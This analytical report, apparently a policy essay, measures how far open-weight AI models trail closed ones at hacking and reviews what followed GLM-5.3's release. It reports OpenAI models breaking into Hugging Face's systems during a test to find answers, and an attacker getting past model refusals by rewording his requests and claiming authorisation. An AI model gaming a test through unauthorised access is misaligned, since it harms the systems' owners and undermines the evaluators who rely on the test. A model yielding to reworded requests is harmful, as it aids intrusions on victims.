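Nearly all of this evidence is about beginners. A trained biologist already has the manual skills that the participants lacked, and may need only some specialist knowledge from a neighbouring field, the kind of help on which the models score best. But experts also need less help, so it isn't clear whether they or beginners gain more. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. According to GovAI's article, trials of experts will need new designs, which it recommends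 starting to test now.

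## How long open models take to match closed ones

The open-closed gap is the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. The gap has been measured most often for hacking, where most estimates from 2026 are between four and eight months.

### Matching scores and subtracting dates

Researchers measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by giving both the same test. They find the earliest closed model that scored about as well as a given open-weight model, and count the time between the two releases. If a closed model released on 1 February solves 60% of the tasks, and the first open-weight model to do as well is released on 1 June, the gap is four months.

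The comparison has to use the earliest closed model that reached the open model's score. If another company released a cheaper closed model in May that also solved 60%, comparing the open model with that one would shrink the gap to a month. The gap also depends on the day it is measured. If nobody publishes a better open-weight model by 1 September, the best one available will still be at the level closed models reached in February, seven months earlier. An estimate made right after a strong open release will therefore be shorter than an average over the whole year.

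### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this method to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and to DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI considers 18 of the tasks feasible for a technical person who knows little about security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years' experience, and eight only for an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

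GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models for hacking even at release.

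AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2's results on both the tasks and the network, but V4-Pro's network result implies a lag of more than 7 months. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but two newer models are a small sample.

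The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed. For a criminal with little money, the lower price may matter more than having to wait a few months for an open model.

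### Kimi K3 and its successor

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, did not repeat it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a network attack test, while the best US models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. On the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, it never ran its own code, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

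Moonshot's next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a newer closed model, Anthropic's Mythos 5 of June 2026, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. Each successful attack cost about $42.

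Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the gap was about four months to the announcement and up to five months to the release of the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

By then, however, closed models had improved further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an even harder network, where the testers had not planted a way in. The two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never did. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models are likely to reach the current level of closed models in 2027.

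### Estimates from indexes and surveys

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's cyber index, which draws on several hacking tests, and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The size of the gap depends on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, restate the finding as a match with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If that wording is exact, it counts back from October to about April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap would then have been about four months when GLM-5.3 was announced in August.

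According to the news site The Decoder, a Lyptus Research study found that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. The study rates each model by how long the hardest tasks it can complete would take a person, and found that this time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models can therefore handle attacks that would take a person about half as long as those the best closed models can handle.

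In one of its two estimates, *SoK*, a survey of AI in software security (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), found that open models trail closed ones by about 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 months. The estimate uses scores on twelve security benchmarks from models that had set a record among open or closed models since 2024, with a separate trend fitted to each group.

For the second, they looked for when a system first did the work on real software without human help. They counted a system only if most of its results proved correct. The first system to qualify for finding and confirming flaws did so around June 2025. The first with open weights followed about ten months later, in April 2026, when Chrome confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. At expert accuracy, roughly nine correct results in ten, the gap was almost 14 months, from August 2025 to October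 2026.

Lbath and colleagues call the gaps of ten and 14 months upper bounds, because someone may have used an open model this way earlier without publishing it. The date for closed models could also be too late. If a company's closed system had reached the standard in private before June 2025, the real gap would be longer than ten months.

DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved the expert result in October 2026, but it already existed in April, when CAISI tested it. The 14 months therefore also include the time until someone built suitable software around the model, tried it on a real product and published the result.

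### Why the figures differ

| Source | Open-weight model | What it compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 4 and 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 4 to 5 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research | Several | Length of feasible tasks | 5.7 |
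| Lbath and colleagues | Record-setting models since 2024 | Twelve benchmarks | About 8 |
| Lbath and colleagues | First systems to qualify | Results on real software | 10 to 14 |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different start and end dates. Lbath and colleagues count four months, which agrees with CAISI's estimate, from Mythos Preview's release to selected partners until GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues count five months for the same pair because they end at the date of their own article in late September. Counting from the day Anthropic first had a working Mythos would give a longer gap than either.

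The measured gap also depends on the test. GLM-5.3 was almost level with Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, but an index that includes other skills can place it further back. On old tests, an open model can appear to have caught up because the questions are too easy to show the difference. Epoch AI notes that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, with scores close to the maximum. These benchmarks hid a large difference in exploit building.

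The longer figures from real software measure how soon people get good results from an open model and report them. Four to seven months is the better estimate of how long an ability takes to reach open models.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models, although AISI put it only months behind. Both descriptions are accurate because closed models improved so quickly in the spring of 2026 that a lag of months meant a large gap in ability.

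### Other fields have other gaps

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's measurements, which vary by subject. On its index of general ability, open models were on average three months behind in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, they were about seven months behind. The general gap grew slightly during a period in which AISI found the hacking gap shrinking. (Epoch's 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates every model compared here.)

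A single model's lag can also vary by skill. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives V4 Pro's overall lag as eight months, but AISI had placed it five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. Kimi K3 was strong in general but much weaker at hacking. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. A US official has accused the company of copying from Anthropic in this way. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking only a few months later.

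Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from April 2026, argues against treating the gap as fixed. It predicts that open models will fall behind in general ability but stay fairly close in programming, where there is plenty of public code to train on. Laboratory biology has no equivalent supply of recorded successes and failures, so its gap could be longer, though it could be shorter for written knowledge, which is easier to collect. The hacking figures can't show how long the gap in biology is, and AISI says its results allow no conclusions about other abilities.

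### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time before an AI ability spreads an adaptation buffer, when society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. She argues that trying to contain a dangerous AI ability forever would become just as intrusive, and would fail anyway.

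She would rather use the delay to prepare, and many of the measures she proposes don't involve AI. Governments could help power and water companies prepare for AI-driven attacks, and software makers could build the best closed models into their defences before attackers have anything comparable. Against biological threats, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly.

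The buffer can be longer or shorter than the open-closed gap. It begins when people can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it. In April 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help beginners make known pathogens, a month before Anthropic tightened its protections because of that risk. But if a company keeps a new ability secret, outsiders have less time than the gap suggests.

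Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier and delaying their wide release. She admits that the buffer may still be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which share a base model, illustrates this risk.

### Delays that developers choose

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for a planned two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. A two-week delay lengthens a four-month gap by about 12%. Partners could use that time to scan their own software, but many organisations need more than two weeks to install a fix.

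Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. The published model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, and it matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

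The cuts probably delayed attackers very little, because Moonshot's figures also show DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash at 85.7%. An attacker who wanted the missing skill could download a rival's model. Removing more material might have a larger effect, but one developer can't extend the gap for long unless the others with comparable models do something similar.

### What happens during and after the gap

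The gap ends when people can obtain an ability through open weights. Harm may come much later, or earlier through a closed model. People who obtain the weights may also be unable to run them. Interconnects roughly estimates that a model of the size it assumes for Mythos would need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day. Most amateurs couldn't afford to run it privately. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a good home computer match the best closed models within a year. This gives a rough date for private use on ordinary equipment.

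The gap helps defenders only if they act before it closes. Finding flaws early with Mythos Preview doesn't help until someone fixes them. By November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed at most a quarter of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, according to Lbath and colleagues.

Many defenders also lack access to the closed model. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. A hospital in Spain or a bank in Indonesia may therefore have had to prepare without it, getting access to a model of similar strength only when attackers did.

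## What followed the release of GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of the warnings about open-weight models. In laboratory tests, it built browser exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Several people had predicted what would happen if criminals got hold of such a model. By early December 2026, GLM-5.3 had been publicly downloadable for about fourteen weeks, and news coverage of it consisted of tests and warnings, with no attack that investigators had publicly tied to the model. This outcome is hard to interpret because a wave of critical software flaws appeared that same autumn.

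### The release dates

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August. Z.ai planned to hold the weights back for two weeks, which would have put their release on 28 August. Lbath and colleagues date the model's Hugging Face page to August, so the weights most likely came out between 28 and 31 August.

People could start preparing before the weights of GLM-5.3 were released. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which appeared while the weights were still pending, lists prices for using the model through Z.ai's service. It also reports that the company had just published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters compared with GLM-5.3's 753 billion. An attacker could have built tools around Flash and switched to the larger model when it was released.

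With Flash, individuals could also afford the hardware. The programming blog jyn.dev estimates that a machine to run it costs $5,000 to $15,000. It also describes an altered version that, according to its makers, refuses nothing on a standard test of harmful requests. The blog has no hacking scores for Flash and assumes the model is about as good as the full GLM-5.3 or slightly worse.

### The warnings

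In its April announcement, Anthropic said that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that "the fallout—for economies, public safety, and national security—could be severe". Two days later Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, predicted that attackers with the model would have "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" against nearly all software and that "it would be chaos". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.) On 10 April Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

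Anthropic, Wiblin and Mowshowitz gave no deadline and didn't say how much damage would bear out their warnings. Anthropic's phrase "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. Wiblin and Mowshowitz made stronger claims, but about Mythos Preview itself falling into the wrong hands that spring, when defenders had barely begun to use it.

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep AI with such abilities away from attackers. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably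 "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, and a fairly small increase in attacks would be enough to prove him right.

### Lambert's "more or less fine"

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the warnings were exaggerated. He had argued there in April that an open Mythos would help the best attackers but "won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet", mainly because such a large model would be expensive to run. He guessed it would have about eight trillion parameters.

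About a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, he went further, arguing that the model had crossed the threshold people feared and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos would have left the world "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. He considered the warnings a testable prediction that was on course to be proved wrong.

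A quiet September after the release of GLM-5.3 doesn't show that April would have been quiet if Mythos had been released openly then. Between the two releases, Anthropic's partners had more than four months to search important software for flaws and begin repairing them. Attackers using Mythos in April would have faced the same software before any of that work.

His earlier argument about cost is also weaker now. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth of the parameters he assumed for Mythos, and Flash runs on a machine that costs about as much as a used car. If little misuse has followed the release, expensive hardware is unlikely to be the main reason.

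On 30 October, after that month's wave of flaws, Lambert (2026) partly revised his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He wrote that he largely stood by his earlier piece, "but I'm nervous about it". He admitted that he should have explained what "fine" meant, since the word was too mild for readers who hadn't expected turbulence, and that he should have given more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He now expected "a forced industry update to a new way of working with software", which would be expensive and take hard work.

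His forecast changed less than his wording, and he still expected people to muddle through. So far, he wrote, the chaos had affected only those who run large digital products, though that could change. He saw only "a fine line" between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He took a Wall Street Journal report that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working, which is a generous reading because overstretched teams miss things.

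### Black October

The nickname "Black October" came from a post on the social network X, after critical flaws in widely used software became public within days of each other. *Pwn Day 2026* (2026), an online tally for 21 October, counted 46 newly disclosed flaws in nine projects, along with four other serious incidents. More than half of the flaws were in two products, GitLab and Apache Pulsar. According to the tally, the flaws were not equally severe and had no single cause.

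The most alarming were two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, including WordPress. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. The security company Wiz estimated that they affected 70% of the internet.

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that Wiz and another company, Calif, each found the PHP flaws and built exploits with the help of closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. An audit had noted one of the flaws in 2024, but the PHP developers put it aside, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. The developers planned to publish a fix on 22 October. Details leaked, so they released it a day early, but attackers were already trying to use the flaws before it came out. The flaws affected thousands of sites, including those of the Wikimedia Foundation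 and much of the UK government, and many operators shut their servers down.

How much harm followed is unclear. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the security company WatchTowr had seen attempts to exploit both flaws but had not identified the attackers or established how many organisations they had compromised. Two other security companies also commented. Huntress had seen no attacks on its customers by that morning, and SentinelOne warned that attackers could copy passwords from a server's memory without running any code there, which many detection tools would miss. Some organisations may therefore never learn that they were compromised.

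CrowdStrike confirmed a PHP attack that needed no login and no mistake in the website's own code. Some critics called the scare overblown, because language models often produce "exploits" that work only under unrealistic conditions. That is a fair complaint about many AI-written bug reports, but not about this attack.

Other October incidents involved real attackers. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that someone tried to break into the server where the developers of the Alpine Linux operating system keep their code. The developers had upgraded GitLab, but that did not fully fix the flaw, which was also in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on. They rebuilt the server. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions. Lambert points out that the industry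 has a long history of large thefts, so one more is weak evidence about AI's effect.

None of these accounts connects an attacker with GLM-5.3. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used closed models, and the people who attacked PHP servers may have used any model or none. An open-weight model could well have helped them. Silcock writes that when a security fix is announced, people now immediately use their models to find the flaw and build an exploit, and Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 can do this with Firefox. But attackers were already fast before GLM-5.3's weights came out. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure*, attackers began exploiting a different GitLab flaw about two days after it was disclosed on 17 August.

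In mid-November a string of outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, US air traffic and others. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage, which the US director of national intelligence blamed on the rush to patch newly found flaws. If so, that outage came from defending against attacks and would not count as misuse.

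### Attacks with a known model

The 2026 attacks that investigators have tied to AI either involved other models or happened before GLM-5.3's weights were public. In the week that Z.ai announced the model, before it released the weights, the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. "Open-source" may also describe only the agent software, which can run on either open or closed models.

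The security firm OALABS Research traced another case to a young man in Addis Ababa, using a copy of his working files, which included his CV. According to Uren, the man broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave them vague instructions, and they looked up weaknesses, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. He told them the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage rules and Opus flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request more mildly.

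Uren believes that the same man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local machine. The Zhuhai hacker's failed attacks with DeepSeek are a reason for some doubt. If Uren is right, though, GLM-5.3 added little to the risk of ordinary break-ins, because cheaper and older tools were already good enough. It would matter mainly to the smaller number of attackers who need new exploits for well-defended software.

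For Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out only in November, the period is too short to judge.

### Disclosed flaws more than doubled

Lbath and colleagues looked for broader effects in the CVE list, a public register of disclosed software flaws. The list gained 89,749 records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share of flaws rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Among flaws of known age, severe ones that were at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as the year before.

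AI very probably explains a large part of this rise, but the register can't show how large. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, though this share is a lower bound because most records name no tool. GLM-5.3 can't have started the rise, which was under way months before its release.

The growth came mainly from software makers examining their own products. The number of records they issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for outside parties such as independent researchers. Most of these disclosures are therefore good news, because a maker that finds a flaw can repair it. But each one also helps attackers target anyone who updates late. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025.

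The share of credits going to people the list had never credited before also rose, from 51% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, after falling for several years. Lbath and colleagues think that better public and open-weight models made the work accessible to these newcomers. If so, the same models are probably helping other newcomers who find flaws and don't report them, though a register of disclosures can't show how many there are.

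### The time from disclosure to attack

Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in how soon attackers attack new flaws, though one would expect them to do so sooner if AI were helping them. The data came from a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence that someone has attacked it. The table shows this result alongside the other measures they report.

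| Source | What it measures | Result | Covers the period after GLM-5.3's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's catalogue | Median days from CVE record to listing as attacked | 2 to 5 in every year from 2022 to 2026 | No |
| CISA's catalogue | Share listed on or before the day of the record | 24% to 30% a year, no trend | No |
| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of disclosure | Flat | No |
| Mandiant | Average days from fix to first observed attack | 63 in 2018–19, 5 in 2023, about –7 in 2025 | No |
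| Public exploit collections | Median days from CVE record to first public exploit | 1 to 2 in 2020–2025, 5 in 2026 | In part |

The 2026 figures from CISA's catalogue include only flaws disclosed up to mid-July, to allow 90 days for attacks to appear. That cutoff is about six weeks before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, so the figures are evidence about the first months of Mythos Preview and can't be used to argue that GLM-5.3 made no difference. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, published its figures in July and Mandiant published its own in March, both before the release.

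The median can also stay the same while attacks increase. If attackers exploited twice as many flaws as before, each after the same three days, the median would still be three days.

Mandiant's average of minus seven days, which means that attacks began on average a week before the fix, may not contradict the other figures. The sources measure different things, and a few extreme cases can shift an average a lot. Suppose attackers start exploiting nine flaws five days after the fix, and secretly start exploiting a tenth 115 days before it. The average is then minus seven days, but the median is plus five. A few long-running secret attacks could therefore produce Mandiant's result even if the typical flaw is attacked no sooner than before.

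Most of the fall in Mandiant's average also happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software, so attackers had already become much faster without them.

Repairs haven't become noticeably faster overall either. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports of flaws on to software makers, and the median time from report to fix for these flaws has been between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, but that is based on only 28 cases. Chrome's developers were faster with flaws whose reports name an AI system as the finder, fixing them in 16 to 26 days, compared with 36 to 45 days for outside reports in general.

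### Why no attack has surfaced

The head start is probably part of the explanation, and it is the part Anthropic would like best. Fasano and colleagues present it as the purpose of restricting Mythos Preview. It works best where the people who find a flaw also own the code. By early November, outside maintainers had fixed 165 (5%) of the 3,216 unreviewed findings that Anthropic had sent them directly. Users are also not protected until they install a fix, and jyn.dev warns that some critical systems need a visit in person or a carefully staged update. The head start may therefore explain why browsers and large cloud services have held up, but it can't explain why there is no known wave of GLM-5.3 attacks on neglected servers, which have benefited little from it.

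Defenders also use open models. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, looking for answers to the test's problems. Hugging Face investigated with the open-weight GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading US models had made them decline to help. According to *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026), GLM-5.2 helped to contain the intrusion. (The break-in doesn't count as misuse, because nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack the company.) The case shows a drawback of strict safeguards, which can block an investigator for the same reason that they block an attacker. Z.ai also says that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high, and it offers free scans to open-source projects. This work is useful, but one incident and one company's count can't yet explain a lack of attacks across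 the whole internet.

Slow preparation explains the lack of attacks in September better than the lack in December. Epoch AI's researchers had working attacks on Firefox about nine weeks after the weights came out, even though they worked carefully and had a report to write. A professional criminal group could plausibly have done the same by November. But it might not have wanted to if stolen passwords and older tools still brought in enough money.

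The remaining possibility is that attacks have happened but haven't become public. In the Zhuhai case, Unit 42's report came twelve weeks after the hacker's session, even though he had left his files open to the internet. With the same delay, an attack using GLM-5.3 would have to date from before about 12 September to be public by early December, so the record so far would cover roughly the first two weeks after the release. One case is weak evidence for a typical delay, but more careful attackers would take longer to find, and an attack that becomes public may never be traced to a model.

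A disaster of the kind Wiblin described, or the chaos Mowshowitz expected, would however be hard to miss for three months, even if nobody knew which model was behind it. Criminals and hostile states have been able to download a model close to Mythos Preview since the end of August, and nothing on that scale has followed. The warning that its availability alone would bring rapid, visible catastrophe now looks overstated, at least for a world that had a few months to prepare.

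It is too early to tell whether Brockman's milder prediction, of an acceleration, was right. The first sign would be attackers targeting more flaws, or targeting them sooner, and the figures for the autumn are incomplete. For flaws disclosed up to the end of November, the 90-day measure that Lbath and colleagues used can't be completed until the end of February 2027. Even then, it would not show which model the attackers had used.

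## Attack tools, printed guns and published pathogen research

Fourteen weeks without a publicly known attack is long compared with the record of some earlier dangerous publications, but very short compared with that of others. These publications came long before capable AI models, and nobody could take them back. Criminals were using two hacking tools within a month of their publication. More than eleven years passed between the release of printable gun files and a well-documented killing, and three papers on making viruses have led to no known attack.

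### Mirai and EternalBlue

Mirai was a program that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers that still had weak factory-set passwords. Its operator could order hundreds of thousands of these devices to flood a website with traffic until it stopped working. Mirai appeared in August 2016, and someone posted its source code on a hacking forum on 30 September. On 21 October, attackers used their own version to disrupt Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Twitter, PayPal and Amazon became hard or impossible to reach for several hours.

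The attack came only 21 days after the code was released, but the attackers already had experience. One of them, a juvenile at the time, had been running botnets (networks of hijacked devices) with others since about 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*. The group built its version in September and October, so it may have started before the code was public. The group was targeting Sony's PlayStation Network, and the wider disruption was a side effect. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue.

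Mirai had also done serious damage before anyone published its code. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, dates a record-breaking attack on Brian Krebs's website to 21 September. The release let more attackers use the code, and by mid-October newer botnets had overtaken the original. The researchers eventually found 33 clusters of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests several competing operators. The cluster that attacked Dyn was the largest by one measure, although samples of its code showed no sign of further development, so the published version was apparently good enough.

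Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks through February 2017. They began monitoring attack orders only three days before the release, so we can't tell how many of these attacks the release caused.

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. The group known as the Shadow Brokers leaked it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft published a fix, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). The WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world on 12 May, 28 days after the leak.

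Other criminals had used the same exploit before WannaCry. While studying WannaCry, researchers at the security company Proofpoint connected a vulnerable computer to the internet, and within 20 minutes the exploit had been used to add it to a different criminal network, which secretly generated cryptocurrency on people's machines. *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates this campaign to 2 May at the latest and possibly to 24 April. The delay from leak to misuse was therefore at most 18 days, and perhaps only ten. Three of the payment addresses had collected more than $43,000. Proofpoint found the campaign only because it was investigating WannaCry, a much more conspicuous attack, so on 11 May an observer could easily have thought that nearly four weeks had passed without harm.

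Microsoft's fix protected only those who had installed it. The English health service's digital agency sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to update. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that most of the infected devices ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. A researcher limited the damage by finding a way to switch WannaCry off on the evening of the attack.

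### Printed guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a US group, published files for the Liberator, a pistol made almost entirely of 3D-printed parts. *Printing Terror*, a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports more than 100,000 downloads in two days. Within a week, two British journalists had printed the parts and carried them onto a Eurostar train. Commentators warned of hijackings and assassinations, but neither had happened when the study came out in 2024.

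The first killing with a printed gun is hard to date. In October 2019 a far-right gunman in Halle, Germany, killed two people with a homemade gun that had some printed parts, but the gun was mostly steel, and researchers told 3D Printing Industry that it would have worked without the printed parts. It is also unclear whether a printed gun was used in a killing in Rhode Island on 1 January 2020. Police first said that the gun appeared to be printed, but a firearms expert quoted in *Was the Gun Used to Kill a Rhode Island Woman 3D Printed* (2020) thought from photographs that it more likely came from a kit. The Rhode Island Attorney General's *Following trial, New York man sentenced to double life in state prison* (2023) calls it a "ghost gun", a term for any untraceable homemade gun, printed or not.

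The first well-documented case is the killing of Brian Thompson, head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Two people who know printed guns well recognised the weapon police found on the suspect as a particular printed design, according to 404 Media's *UnitedHealthcare Shooting Person of Interest Had 3D Printed Glock*. RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, calls the killing the first high-profile assassination involving a printed gun.

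That puts the delay at no more than 11 years and 7 months, and it may be years shorter. Between 2016 and 2021, US authorities received reports of homemade guns in 692 investigations of homicide or attempted homicide, according to a figure quoted in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024). The figure covers every kind of homemade gun, and some of them may well have been printed.

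Police seizures show more clearly when printed guns became common. Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected 186 cases worldwide, starting with an arrest in Japan in mid-2014. They found fewer than ten a year until 2020 and then far more. Only eight cases reportedly involved someone firing the gun. Michigan Public (2025), citing data from the campaign group Everytown, reported that police in 20 US cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Manufactur3D's *Recoveries of 3D printed guns rise sharply in New York* reports that recoveries there rose from 100 in 2019 to 637 in 2024. Printed guns are still a small share of the guns police recover in these places.

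Seizures have continued since. New Zealand police seized 1,489 printed parts in one week of October 2026, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026), though one gun can contain many parts. Some of the rise everywhere must come from police learning to recognise printed guns and reporting them more often, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold increase.

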